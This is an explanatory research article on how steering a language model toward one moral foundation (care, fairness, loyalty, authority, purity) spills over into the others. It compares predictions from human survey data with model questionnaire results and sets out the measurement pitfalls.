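# Spillover among moral foundations when one foundation is steered in a language model

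## Moral foundations, steering and the meaning of spillover

Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in social psychology, sorts the concerns people draw on when they judge right and wrong into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists developed it to explain why moral codes differ so much between cultures and political camps yet share recurring themes. They measure the foundations mainly with questionnaires, and in the past few years researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. Some have also tried to change the models' answers, for example by making a model put more weight on loyalty. Spillover is any change that such an attempt causes in the other four foundations.

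People take moral advice from chatbots, and *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) cites evidence that this advice changes their judgments, along with calls for models that can adopt whatever moral perspective a user requests. A developer might build an assistant for a veterans' association, raise its loyalty score, check that loyalty went up, and release the product. If authority went up as well, the assistant may now favour the commanding officer whenever a veteran describes a grievance against one, and the developer won't have tested for that. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) had a similar worry in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, that a model's moral stance could affect its behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated to morals.

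Spillover also bears on the scientific question of whether a model has learned the structure of human moral opinion along with its vocabulary. In surveys, people's scores for care and fairness tend to correlate, as do their scores for loyalty, authority and purity. If steering a model on loyalty also shifted authority and purity but not care and fairness, that would be some sign that the model had learned this structure.

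### Where the five foundations come from

Moral foundations theory began with four foundations. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) drew on five earlier works: two on what all human societies share, two on how they differ, and one on the beginnings of morality in other primates. From each work, they listed the social situations that people or chimpanzees were reported to react to with clear approval or disapproval, then counted how many works mentioned each situation. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity because so many societies have moral rules about food, sex, menstruation and the handling of corpses, which concern for how people treat each other does not by itself explain.

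A footnote in the article names loyalty as the best candidate for a fifth foundation, while the main table lists it among the virtues of hierarchy, next to obedience and deference. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, gave loyalty its own foundation because they thought concern for one's group was probably separate from concern for rank. Since the theory itself once grouped loyalty with authority, it would be unsurprising if a language model did not separate them cleanly.

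In this theory, a foundation is a readiness to learn certain moral reactions, which culture then shapes. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, compare this to taste. People everywhere have the same few taste receptors, and the world's very different cuisines all have to appeal to human taste. They trace each foundation to a problem that human ancestors faced for a very long time and list things that trigger the foundation today.

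Care evolved to make parents respond to a suffering child, but baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too. Fairness concerns cheating and cooperation, and even a vending machine that takes a dollar without delivering a soda can trigger it. Loyalty holds coalitions together and also appears among sports fans. Authority concerns rank and respect for it, as when an adult finds it hard to call an elderly person by their first name. Purity grew out of disgust, which protects against disease. Haidt and Joseph illustrate it with a story about someone who eats their own dead pet dog. American students felt a flash of disapproval on hearing such stories, then struggled to justify it.

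The names of the foundations vary from paper to paper. Many authors write them as pairs, such as care/harm or loyalty/betrayal, and many call purity "sanctity".

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, divided the five moral foundations into two clusters. Care and fairness form the individualizing cluster, and loyalty, authority and purity form the binding cluster. The division rests on the idea that societies limit selfishness in two ways. They can protect individuals directly, through law and by teaching respect for other people's rights, or they can strengthen groups and institutions and tie people to roles and duties. In American politics, Graham and his colleagues expected liberals to rely mainly on the individualizing foundations and conservatives to rely on all five more evenly. They warned against equating the clusters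 with left and right everywhere, because socialist movements have put the group above the individual, and libertarians, usually counted on the right, prize individual liberty.

The binding and individualizing clusters are not opposites. Skórski (2026) points out in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* that a person who endorses the binding foundations may value the individualizing ones too. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect authority to rise when loyalty does, but no particular reason to expect care to fall.

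The researchers who developed moral foundations theory never regarded their list of five as final, and later changes to it affect how spillover is measured. In 2012 Haidt proposed liberty as a sixth foundation. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an aversion to domination that often conflicts with authority. The original 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) has no questions on liberty, so researchers who want to measure it have to add their own. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* added nine.

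The other change splits fairness in two. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues separated equality, which demands equal treatment and identical shares, from proportionality, which demands that rewards and punishments match effort, merit or guilt. If two colleagues divide a bonus, equality requires that each get half, while proportionality requires that whoever did more of the work get more. Someone can want merit rewarded and still want less inequality in society, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. The revised questionnaire from this work, the MFQ-2 (2023), therefore gives six scores. Some psychologists now count proportionality among the binding foundations, so anyone using the two clusters has to decide where to put it.

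### Three ways to push a model

The simplest way to steer a model is with a prompt, which is text placed before the question that tells the model what to value or whom to imitate. A prompt for loyalty might read "You believe that standing by your group comes before everything else." The prompt doesn't change the model itself, and its effect ends when the developer removes it. The wording matters a good deal. Haidt and Joseph observed that loyalty to friends rests on reciprocity while loyalty to chiefs and generals rests on hierarchy, so a prompt about loyalty to friends could also affect fairness, while one about loyalty to leaders could affect authority. Abdulhai and colleagues tried several prompts for each foundation and kept the one that raised it most relative to the other four. This is sensible for researchers who want to raise one foundation alone, but it favors prompts with little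 spillover, so figures from such prompts probably understate the spillover from an ordinary instruction.

In fine-tuning, the developer continues the model's training on a much smaller set of texts. This adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that determine what the model produces, so the change affects every later conversation, whatever the prompt. Suitable texts for moral foundations already exist. Skórski describes two public collections, one of 17,886 Reddit posts and one of 33,858 tweets, in which several trained annotators marked each post for the five foundations. A typical example for authority is "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation." Collections like these are mostly used to train classifiers, which label text, but a developer could also train a chatbot on just the authority posts.

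Real moral language seldom expresses only one foundation. Among the 4,711 tweets about the #MeToo movement, at least one annotator saw authority in 66 percent and purity in 53 percent. The shares for all five foundations add up to 237 percent, an average of more than two foundations per tweet. A training set named for one foundation may therefore push several at once, and some of the spillover would then come from the texts rather than from any link inside the model.

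Activation steering changes a language model's internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads from this list, computes a result and adds it back. The running total is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it a standard object of study. *Talking Heads* describes how models write features into small parts of the stream for later layers to read. Each component of the model contributes to the stream by addition, as *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains, so a researcher can add a contribution too.

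What the researcher adds is a steering vector. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses the simplest recipe, which needs only a pair of contrasting prompts, for instance one expressing loyalty and one expressing betrayal. The researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracts:

v = h(loyalty prompt) − h(betrayal prompt)

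While the model answers the questionnaire, the researcher replaces h, the numbers in the stream at that layer, with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes toward betrayal. With a single pair of prompts, v also contains any other differences between them, such as tone or length, so some researchers average over many pairs to reduce this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate vector for each foundation, adding it to amplify the foundation and reversing it to suppress it. The Norwegian study also builds vectors for the individualizing and binding clusters as wholes. These are less useful for studying spillover within a cluster, because they already target every foundation in it.

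### The spillover matrix

To measure spillover, a researcher gives the model a questionnaire and records its five scores, which are the baseline. (Getting a meaningful score out of a model with a questionnaire written for people is a problem of its own.) The researcher then pushes the model toward one foundation, the target, and gives it the questionnaire again. After doing this for each of the five in turn, the researcher can fill in a table with five rows and five columns, the spillover matrix M:

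M_ij = (score on foundation j when foundation i is the target) − (baseline score on foundation j)

The five diagonal entries, M_ii, are the intended effects, and the other twenty are spillover. The matrix need not be symmetric. For example, steering toward loyalty could raise authority a lot, while steering toward authority barely changes loyalty. A correlation between survey answers can't show this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

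Raw changes are hard to compare because a forceful prompt moves everything further than a weak vector does. It helps to divide each row by its diagonal entry. The resulting ratio, M_ij / M_ii, is the movement in foundation j per point of movement in the target. A ratio of 0 means no spillover, 1 means the other foundation moved as far as the target, and a negative ratio means it moved the opposite way. Ratios also let a researcher compare a push up with a push down, because the signs of M_ij and M_ii flip together.

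To find out whether spillover follows the human clusters, one more step reduces each row to a single number, the cluster index:

C_i = (mean ratio of the other foundations in the target's cluster) − (mean ratio of the foundations outside it)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a prompt targets loyalty.

| Foundation | Cluster | Change from baseline | Ratio to target |
|---|---|---|---|
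| Loyalty (target) | Binding | +2 | 1 |
| Authority | Binding | +1 | 0.5 |
| Purity | Binding | +1 | 0.5 |
| Care | Individualizing | 0 | 0 |
| Fairness | Individualizing | 0 | 0 |

The mean ratio inside the target's cluster, excluding the target, is 0.5, and the mean ratio outside it is 0, so the index is 0.5. An index near zero would mean that average spillover, however large, was about the same in both clusters, and a negative index would mean that it was larger in the other cluster. If the prompt had simply made the model agree more with every statement, raising all five scores by one point, each ratio would be 1 and the index would be 0.

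Different patterns of spillover can give the same index. If authority had risen by 2 and purity had not changed, the index would still be 0.5. When care is the target, fairness is the only other foundation in its cluster, so half of the calculation rests on one score and will be noisier than for loyalty. The ratio also becomes useless when the target barely moves, because dividing small chance changes in the other columns by a tiny diagonal entry produces enormous ratios. This can easily happen with a foundation whose baseline is already close to the top of the scale.

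The most misleading case is flattening, in which an intervention moves all five scores toward one common value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model starts at 4.5 on care and fairness and at 2 on the other three, on a scale from 0 to 5, and that a clumsy prompt for loyalty moves every score to 3. Loyalty, authority and purity each rise by 1, while care and fairness each fall by 1.5. The index comes to 1 − (−1.5) = 2.5, five times the figure in the table, because the baseline scores were already clustered and the prompt erased that pattern. The prompt had no specific effect on loyalty, but the result could be mistaken for strong evidence of the human clusters. The row for care would reveal the problem, because a prompt meant to raise care would lower it by 1.5 if it had the same flattening effect.

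## What human survey data predict

Human surveys provide a pattern for judging whether spillover in a model looks human. The correlations between foundations show how much two people who differ on one foundation tend to differ on the other four. They don't measure spillover directly, because surveys record what people already think without trying to change it.

### From correlations to a predicted matrix

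The figures in the table come from 1,282 adults in Norway who filled in a translated MFQ-30 on a web panel in September 2021. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* compares its models with this sample. Each foundation has six items rated from 1 to 6, so its score runs from 6 to 36. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.

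| Foundation | Mean | SD | Correlation with care | with fairness | with loyalty | with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | 4.2 | | | | |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 3.8 | .61 | | | |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 4.6 | .37 | .30 | | |
| Authority | 22.0 | 4.5 | .18 | .08 | .67 | |
| Purity | 20.0 | 5.0 | .32 | .22 | .64 | .65 |

Care and fairness correlate at .61, and the three binding foundations correlate at .64 to .67 with one another. Correlations between these two clusters are weaker, from .08 to .37, but all are positive.

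In the Norwegian data, a person who scores one SD (4.6 points) above average on loyalty is expected to score above average on the other foundations too. The expected difference on each foundation is its correlation with loyalty multiplied by its own SD. For authority this gives .67 × 4.5, or about 3.0 points. The same calculation gives 3.2 points for purity, 1.6 for care and 1.1 for fairness. A model that lost points on care when steered toward loyalty would depart from this pattern.

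Individuals vary widely around these averages. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 18 percent of people at that level of loyalty score below average on authority, and about 35 percent score below average on care.

Dividing each expected difference by the 4.6 points of loyalty gives the kind of ratio used in the spillover matrix. Repeating this for every foundation gives a full predicted matrix, with the cluster index for each row at the end.

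| Target | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Cluster index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Loyalty | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.37 |

The clusters appear in every row, but some are stronger than others. Authority has the highest index because it is so weakly related to care and fairness. Care has the lowest because people who score high on care also tend to score somewhat higher on loyalty and purity. A researcher who steered a model only on care could therefore find weak clustering that still matches the human data. The small asymmetries in the table, such as 0.70 from loyalty to purity but 0.59 from purity to loyalty, come only from the foundations' different SDs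 and are not evidence about cause.

Measurement noise makes the true links look weaker than they are. Psychologists often gauge it with Cronbach's alpha, a figure that is close to 1 when the items of a scale agree well with each other. In the Norwegian sample alpha is .62 for care, .64 for fairness and between .68 and .72 for the binding foundations, which is mediocre. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. For care and fairness:

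.61 / √(.62 × .64) = .97

The corrected correlations among the binding foundations run from .90 to .96, and those between the clusters from .12 to .56. Atari and colleagues point out that alpha tends to understate reliability, so these values are probably somewhat too high. Even so, the questionnaire barely distinguishes care from fairness in this sample, or loyalty from authority. Noise also shrinks the ratios in the predicted matrix. A model that had learned the Norwegian pattern and answered without noise should show more spillover than the table does, perhaps 0.92 from loyalty to authority instead of 0.66.

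British data show much the same pattern. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, report correlations for 322 adults recruited through Reddit and Facebook. Care and fairness correlated at .59 and the binding foundations correlated with one another at .63 to .73, while correlations between the two clusters ranged from .05 to .27.

Correlations between clusters may be weak partly because of the rating scale. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, found that care scores bunch near the top of the scale and purity scores near the bottom, which leaves them little room to vary and limits how strongly they can correlate with other scores.

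### Four rival predictions

At least four accounts of how the foundations hang together are possible, and each implies a different spillover matrix.

The simplest hypothesis is that the foundations are separate. Steering a model on one foundation, such as loyalty, would then change only that foundation. A developer who tests only the target foundation implicitly assumes this.

On the two-cluster account, loyalty, authority and purity share something that care and fairness lack. Steering a model toward loyalty should therefore also raise authority and purity, and leave care and fairness roughly unchanged.

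A third possibility is one general moral factor, so that people differ mainly in how much they moralize anything at all. The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that all moral judgment is ultimately about harm, which gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. On this view, people condemn flag-burning or a strange sexual practice because they see a victim, such as the nation, a child or the soul of the person doing it. Atari and colleagues reject this theory and other attempts to reduce morality to one principle. They object that its supporters developed it with Western populations and don't explain why humans should have only one morality.

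If all five foundations have harm in common, steering on any of them might raise the rest. The theory also suggests that making a model more sensitive to harm in general should raise all five scores, whereas making it see more harm in disloyalty might raise only loyalty. The row for care would then contain larger ratios than the column for care. The Norwegian figures offer no support for this, but correlations could not reveal such an asymmetry.

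A general factor might simply reflect a tendency to agree with questionnaire items. Zakharin, Bates and Jonason (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, point out that the MFQ-30 has no reverse-coded items, meaning items where agreement would lower the score. A person who tends to agree with any item therefore scores high on all five foundations, as would a model whose prompt had made it more agreeable.

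In the fourth account, spillover follows a political profile. In American surveys, conservatives score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberals score slightly higher on care and fairness. Graham and colleagues described this pattern in 2009, and others have replicated it several times. In Norway, *Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters* (2024) found that people on the left score high on care and fairness and low on the binding foundations, while people on the right give the two clusters more equal weight. If a loyalty prompt makes a model answer like a conservative, authority and purity should rise and care and fairness should fall.

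Some foundations predict political position more strongly than others. Atari and colleagues surveyed 3,902 people in 19 nations with the MFQ-2 and used all six foundation scores together to predict where people placed themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right. With the other scores held constant, an extra point of authority went with a position 0.55 points further right, compared with 0.24 for loyalty and 0.13 for purity. An extra point of proportionality also went with a position further right, by 0.30 points, as with these three binding foundations. An extra point of equality went with a position 0.57 points further left, compared with 0.25 for care. A political profile should therefore be clearest when the steered foundation is authority or equality.

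For a model steered toward loyalty, the accounts compare as follows.

| Account | Authority and purity | Care and fairness | Cluster index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate foundations | No change | No change | 0 |
| Two clusters | Rise | Little change | Above 0 |
| One general factor | Rise | Rise about as much | Near 0 |
| Political profile | Rise | Fall | Above 0 |

The cluster index alone can't separate these accounts, so a researcher also has to look at the size and sign of the ratios. But flattening can produce the same signs in the loyalty row as a political profile. A researcher can again use the care row to distinguish them, because under a political profile, steering toward care should raise care and fairness and lower the other three foundations.

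None of the accounts fits the Norwegian numbers perfectly. The numbers look like two clusters plus a general factor, which is why the ratios between clusters are small but positive. They predict that no absolute score should fall, but the political profile may still appear in people's priorities. Centring, which subtracts each person's own average from their scores, shows this. In the worked example, the five differences are 4.6, 3.0, 3.2, 1.6 and 1.1, with an average of 2.7. After centring, loyalty is up by 1.9, authority by 0.3 and purity by 0.5, while care is down by 1.1 and fairness by 1.6. A very loyal Norwegian tends to care slightly more than average about suffering and unfairness, but to rank them lower among their concerns. Whether a steering study finds a political profile may depend on whether it reports raw or centred scores.

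### How well the two clusters hold up

Psychologists have argued for fifteen years about whether the questionnaire measures five things, two things or some other number. They mostly try to settle such questions with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among answers to the 30 items. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well the resulting model reproduces the data. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 for a good model. The conventional threshold is .95.

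In 2011 Graham and colleagues tested models with one to six factors on 34,476 people who had answered online, most of them in Western countries. A model with five correlated factors fit best, ahead of a two-factor model and one that grouped five factors under two clusters, but its comparative fit index (CFI) was only .824. Zakharin and colleagues list the results of later studies, showing that nobody had since found a model of the full questionnaire that met the usual threshold for acceptable fit.

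They then built a model one component at a time, using half of a British sample of 2,039 adults. They checked it on the other half and tested it unchanged on four existing datasets. The table gives the CFI for two of these datasets, one of visitors to a website on moral psychology and one of Chinese students. From the third row on, each model adds to the one in the row above.

| Model | Website visitors, mostly Western (7,130) | Chinese students (452) |
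|---|---|---|
| Two factors | .750 | .585 |
| Five factors | .813 | .607 |
| Plus the two item formats | .877 | .794 |
| Plus the two clusters | .913 | .835 |
| Plus two more foundations | .931 | .871 |
| Plus a left–right "tilt" | .955 | .911 |
| Plus a general factor | .971 | .932 |

The item formats matter because people use relevance and agreement scales differently, whatever the topic. In half of the MFQ-30, people rate how relevant a consideration is to moral judgment, and in the other half they rate how much they agree with statements. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, also found a much better model fit after accounting for this difference, in five samples totaling 464,229 people. In the Chinese sample, this improved the fit more than anything else did.

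The final model partly supports three of the rival accounts, since it requires the two clusters, a general factor and the tilt. The general factor could be real moral concern or just readiness to agree. On the tilt, items about care and fairness load positively and items about authority and purity load negatively. The strongest loading is −.54, for "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". The tilt and the general factor push the correlations between clusters in opposite directions, which may be why those correlations are small.

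This model should fit well because it estimates 232 quantities, compared with 100 for the plain five-factor model, yet its fit among the Chinese students still fell below the threshold. Its success in the new samples does support it, as does the improvement in fit from each added component in every one of those samples. The model also fit better when the clusters influenced the items directly than when they influenced them only through the five foundations. If language models are similar, steering toward loyalty could raise answers about purity through a shared concern for the group, without any link between the two foundations themselves.

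The two additional foundations came from splitting loyalty into loyalty to family and community and loyalty to country, and purity into bodily purity and religious sanctity. Some items also moved to a different foundation. One item asks people whether, as soldiers, they would feel bound by duty to follow an order they disagreed with. The MFQ-30 counts it toward authority, but answers to it correlated with answers about love of country. If the veterans' assistant from the previous section became more patriotic, it could agree more with this item and score higher on authority without having more respect for rank in general. Only one of the six authority items has this problem, but reporting only the five foundation totals would hide it.

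Harper and Rhodes drew a more drastic conclusion, favoring three factors over five. They gave 428 British voters the MFQ-30 and nine items on liberty, then derived the factors from the responses instead of testing a fixed model. A preliminary test had indicated five factors, but they dropped the last two, which contained only a handful of items. The remaining three were traditionalism, which includes most of the binding items; compassion, which combines care and fairness; and liberty. In their second sample, the 322 adults mentioned above, the three-factor model failed at first and reached a CFI of .87 only after they removed some of the items. That was better than five factors (.73) or two (.72), but it also fell short of the threshold for acceptable fit.

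The critics mainly dispute whether there are five foundations. Traditionalism and compassion closely resemble the binding and individualizing clusters, and *A Validation Study of the Extended Relevance Scale using the D3mirt Package* found a similar pair, compassion and conformity, in two American samples. It is less certain how separate the two clusters are, because traditionalism and compassion correlated at −.05 in the first British sample and .30 in the second. Harper and Rhodes recruited the first sample, which was mostly men, partly from political party forums around the time of the Brexit referendum. Highly political respondents may separate the clusters more, but the two samples also differed in other ways and the second analysis used fewer items.

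The clusters are much harder to find outside the West. Atari and colleagues treated the foundations as a network, in which a line joins two foundations if they still correlate once the others are held constant. They then used an algorithm to divide the network into groups. In American data from 262,629 people, the foundations formed two almost unconnected groups, one of care and fairness and the other of loyalty, authority and purity. In 16 of the 19 other nations, the algorithm found only one group. Ireland and New Zealand resembled the United States, with proportionality joining loyalty, authority and purity. Peru also had two groups, but one consisted of equality and purity.

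The national samples had only about 205 people each, so the algorithm may have missed some weaker divisions. But Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) also found only weak support for the two clusters when they gave the MFQ-2 to more than a thousand trainee teachers in Ghana. *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society* (Akhtar, Francis and colleagues, 2023) found that even the five separate scales of the MFQ-30 were unreliable among 370 young adults in Pakistan.

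Whether a result counts as human-like depends on the population used for comparison. If steering a model on loyalty raised all its scores about equally, the result would differ from the American pattern but might be close to the pattern in Egypt or Japan, where the foundations formed a single group. A high cluster index would be evidence that the model had learned the moral structure of a particular set of mostly English-speaking societies. Researchers should say which population they are comparing a model with, and preferably use the language and questionnaire that produced the human figures.

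### Why differences between people don't settle the matter

A deeper weakness of a predicted matrix built from correlations is that it describes how people who differ in loyalty also differ in other ways, while steering makes one respondent more loyal. A correlation across people can even have the opposite sign from the effect of a change within one person. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practised more, but any typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

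People differ in loyalty for many reasons, including upbringing, religion, politics and age, each of which affects the other foundations differently. In the 19 nations that Atari and colleagues surveyed, religiosity was much more strongly associated with purity (coefficient 0.75) than with authority (0.20) or loyalty (0.16). Women also scored higher than men on purity but lower on loyalty and authority, the other two foundations in the binding cluster. Within the individualizing cluster, Zakharin and Bates found that older people were less concerned with equality but equally concerned with care. A correlation across a population averages over all these influences, so an intervention that resembles only one of them, such as a prompt that makes a model sound devout, could produce a very different row in the matrix.

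Harper and Rhodes cite evidence that political views are more stable over time than moral foundations, which suggests that people's politics may shape their foundations rather than the reverse. If so, loyalty and authority would correlate because both follow from politics, and making someone value loyalty more without changing their politics might not change how much they value authority.

An experiment could settle whether changing one moral foundation in people changes the others. Researchers would randomly assign some participants to a treatment that strengthens only loyalty, measure all five foundations, and compare the results with those of an untreated group. They would then do the same for the other four foundations. Atari and colleagues note that the idea of such causal effects has long attracted philosophers and psychologists but "has remained largely unexamined".

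Two related experiments changed the survey questions. Voelkel and Brandt (2019), as described by Harper and Rhodes, asked about loyalty to a labor union instead of loyalty to one's country, and liberals, who usually score low on loyalty, endorsed it at high rates. In an experiment by Ciuk that Zakharin and colleagues summarise, adding partisan and group cues to the items changed how strongly people endorsed them, depending on whether the cues matched their own side. Neither experiment tried to make anyone more loyal, so neither supplies a row of the spillover matrix, but both suggest that the object of loyalty matters a great deal. There is therefore little reason to expect the same spillover from a prompt that makes a model loyal to its country as from one that makes it loyal to striking workers, even though both target the same foundation.

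Correlations between people may predict spillover in a language model better than they predict how one person's views change. A model learns from text by many writers, so it can learn which opinions tend to occur together. When a prompt says that the speaker puts their group before everything else, the model may infer what kind of person is speaking and answer the remaining questions as such a person would. The spillover would then follow the differences between people, because the model would in effect have switched from one person to another. A steering vector need not work this way. It changes the model's internal activations directly, and what else changes depends on how the model represents the foundations.

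## What a moral questionnaire measures in a language model

Each cell of a spillover matrix is the difference between two questionnaire scores, so a fault in the scoring can look like spillover. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, and a language model will produce a number for almost any item, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to loyalty or purity.

### From one item to a score

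Hans Andersen and David Dichas gave the Norwegian MFQ-30 to six models that anyone can download, and they describe their scoring in detail in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. Each item goes into a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence it. The prompt contains the instructions, the item and the six answer options, and it ends with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:". At that point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers keep only the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, rescale them to add up to 1, and take the weighted average:

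expected rating = 1·p_1 + 2·p_2 + … + 6·p_6 = Σ k·p_k

Adding up the six items for a foundation gives its score. Studies that use the MFQ-2 usually report the mean of the items instead.

Abdulhai and colleagues had used a cruder method, giving the model each item 50 times and keeping the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the answer 4 with probability 0.55 and the answer 5 with probability 0.45, and steering swaps the two probabilities. The expected rating rises only from 4.45 to 4.55, but the most common answer will usually jump from 4 to 5. A slightly smaller change might not have moved the most common answer. The expected rating is therefore better for measuring spillover, which is often small.

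Reading the digit probabilities also has a weakness, because rescaling them hides how much probability the digits had to begin with. When Andersen and Dichas asked for a number, one of the Norwegian models, NorMistral-7B, wrote prose. When they read its digit probabilities without "Svar:" at the end of the prompt, the model almost always gave the highest probability to 1, the digit that comes first in its vocabulary. Four different endings to the prompt gave similar rankings of the foundations but different scores, so the wording has to stay the same before and after an intervention.

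Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, took the answer from the model's written text because earlier work had found this more reliable than using first-token probabilities. Researchers have to use the written text for many commercial models, which don't provide token probabilities.

### Attention and scale order

The MFQ-30 includes two items only to catch people who aren't reading. In the English version, people rate how relevant being good at math is to right and wrong, and how much they agree that it is better to do good than to do bad. Andersen and Dichas counted a pass when the first rating was 3 or lower and the second was 4 or higher. They required a model to pass with a probability of at least 92.2 percent, the share of people who passed in the Norwegian sample.

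Three of the six models reached the threshold: Gemma 4-E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-1.5B and two NorMistral models did not. The exact threshold makes little difference, because no model scored between 37.2 and 93.8 percent in any run with one item per conversation. For comparison, a model that gave the six digits equal probability on every item would pass with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent.

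The failing models had average scores close to the human ones because they spread their answers roughly evenly over the digits. An even spread gives 3.5 per item, or 21 per foundation. The Norwegian averages for loyalty, authority and purity are within a point of 21, and those for care and fairness are only about 6 points above it. Gemma 4, which does respond to the content of the items, is no closer on care and fairness, where it scores about 6 points above the human averages. A researcher who looked only at averages could mistake random answering for a human-like moral profile.

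Andersen and Dichas also reversed the scale, so that 1 meant the most and 6 the least, and converted the answers back by subtracting them from 7. Qwen3-8B passed the attention check 99 percent of the time with the scale in its normal order and about 30 percent of the time with it reversed. It seems to have responded to the position of the digits rather than their labels. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed with both orders, but their distance from the Norwegian average still roughly halved when the scale was reversed. Since nobody knows which order gives results closer to the truth, the researchers averaged the results from both.

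A little algebra shows why that helps. Let t be the rating that a model would give without any preference for particular digits, and let b be a preference for higher ones. Then:

normal order: t + b

reversed order: 7 − ((7 − t) + b) = t − b

The average is t, and half the difference is b. This works only if the preference is equally strong in both orders, which Andersen and Dichas could not confirm.

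Suppose an intervention has no moral effect but strengthens the preference for high digits by half a point per item. In the normal order, all five foundation scores rise by 3 points, which looks like the general moral factor from the previous section. In the reversed order, all five fall by 3 points.

Language models' answers to moral questionnaires often depend on the order of the answer options. Among the 17 models that Jung and colleagues tested, between 40 and 72 percent of the MFQ-30 answers stayed the same when the options were reversed, although reversing them has little effect on people. Rewording the items also changed many of the models' answers, but mostly no more than it changed those of 144 Americans who answered both versions.

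### Why separate conversations hide correlations

The human clusters are correlations, and a correlation between loyalty and authority requires pairs of scores that vary together. Questioning a model one item at a time doesn't produce such pairs. Suppose a model gives the answers 3 and 5 a probability of one half each on both a loyalty item and an authority item. Those probabilities would be the same whether its two answers always matched or were unrelated.

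Drawing artificial respondents from these probabilities doesn't help, because each respondent's answer to one item is drawn independently of their other answers. When Andersen and Dichas tried it, the correlations fell toward zero. The independent draws cause this, so it isn't evidence that the foundations are separate in the model.

A researcher could put all the items in one conversation, but then the model's earlier answers are in its context, and it may give later answers that are consistent with them. This format also failed for most of the models in the Norwegian study. Gemma 4 gave usable answers to 27 of the 32 items in the normal order and 19 in the reversed order, and the three Qwen models gave none.

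We can't tell from a model's average scores whether pushing loyalty up would also raise purity. This applies both to how the model ranks the foundations (Gemma 4 rates care and fairness above the other three, as Norwegians do) and to how high it scores on any one of them (Qwen3-14B scores 26.7 on purity, against a human average of 20.0).

The variation therefore has to come from outside the model. One source is an intervention on a single foundation, whose effects the spillover matrix records. Another is a large set of personas, which are descriptions of the person the model should answer as. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) computes six MFQ-2 scores for each persona, and a researcher can correlate these scores across personas.

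A model's foundation scores can shift in groupings that differ from the two clusters found in people. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised scores for authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most foundations. These three were chosen because their effects were large and different, so they don't show what is typical. The results also depend heavily on the choice of personas. A set of American liberals and conservatives would probably reproduce the two human clusters because the researcher had selected personas who already differ in that way.

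Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested 21 models from six companies on the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 116 short scenes of wrongdoing that respondents rate from 0 to 4 for how wrong they are. Across the models, loyalty, authority and purity showed the strongest correlations. Care did not correlate strongly with fairness, but it did correlate with purity and authority. Kirgis suspects that this is because every company trains its models to avoid toxic output. If so, the correlations reflect differences in training between companies and can't be used to predict what happens inside one model when someone steers it.

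### The dispute over validity

Some researchers doubt that human questionnaires measure any trait in a model. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to 365 British people and three GPT models. Each model answered about 400 times, at varying levels of randomness. The researchers looked for the factors behind the answers. The human factors largely matched the theory behind the questionnaires. The factors for two of the models were mostly arbitrary. The third, GPT-4 Turbo, answered some items identically every time, which made the analysis impossible for that model.

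In both of those models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, which apparently grouped together because of their wording, regardless of the trait each was supposed to measure. The MFQ-30 has no reverse-scored items, so a similar effect of wording would not show up there as an odd factor and could be mistaken for general moral concern.

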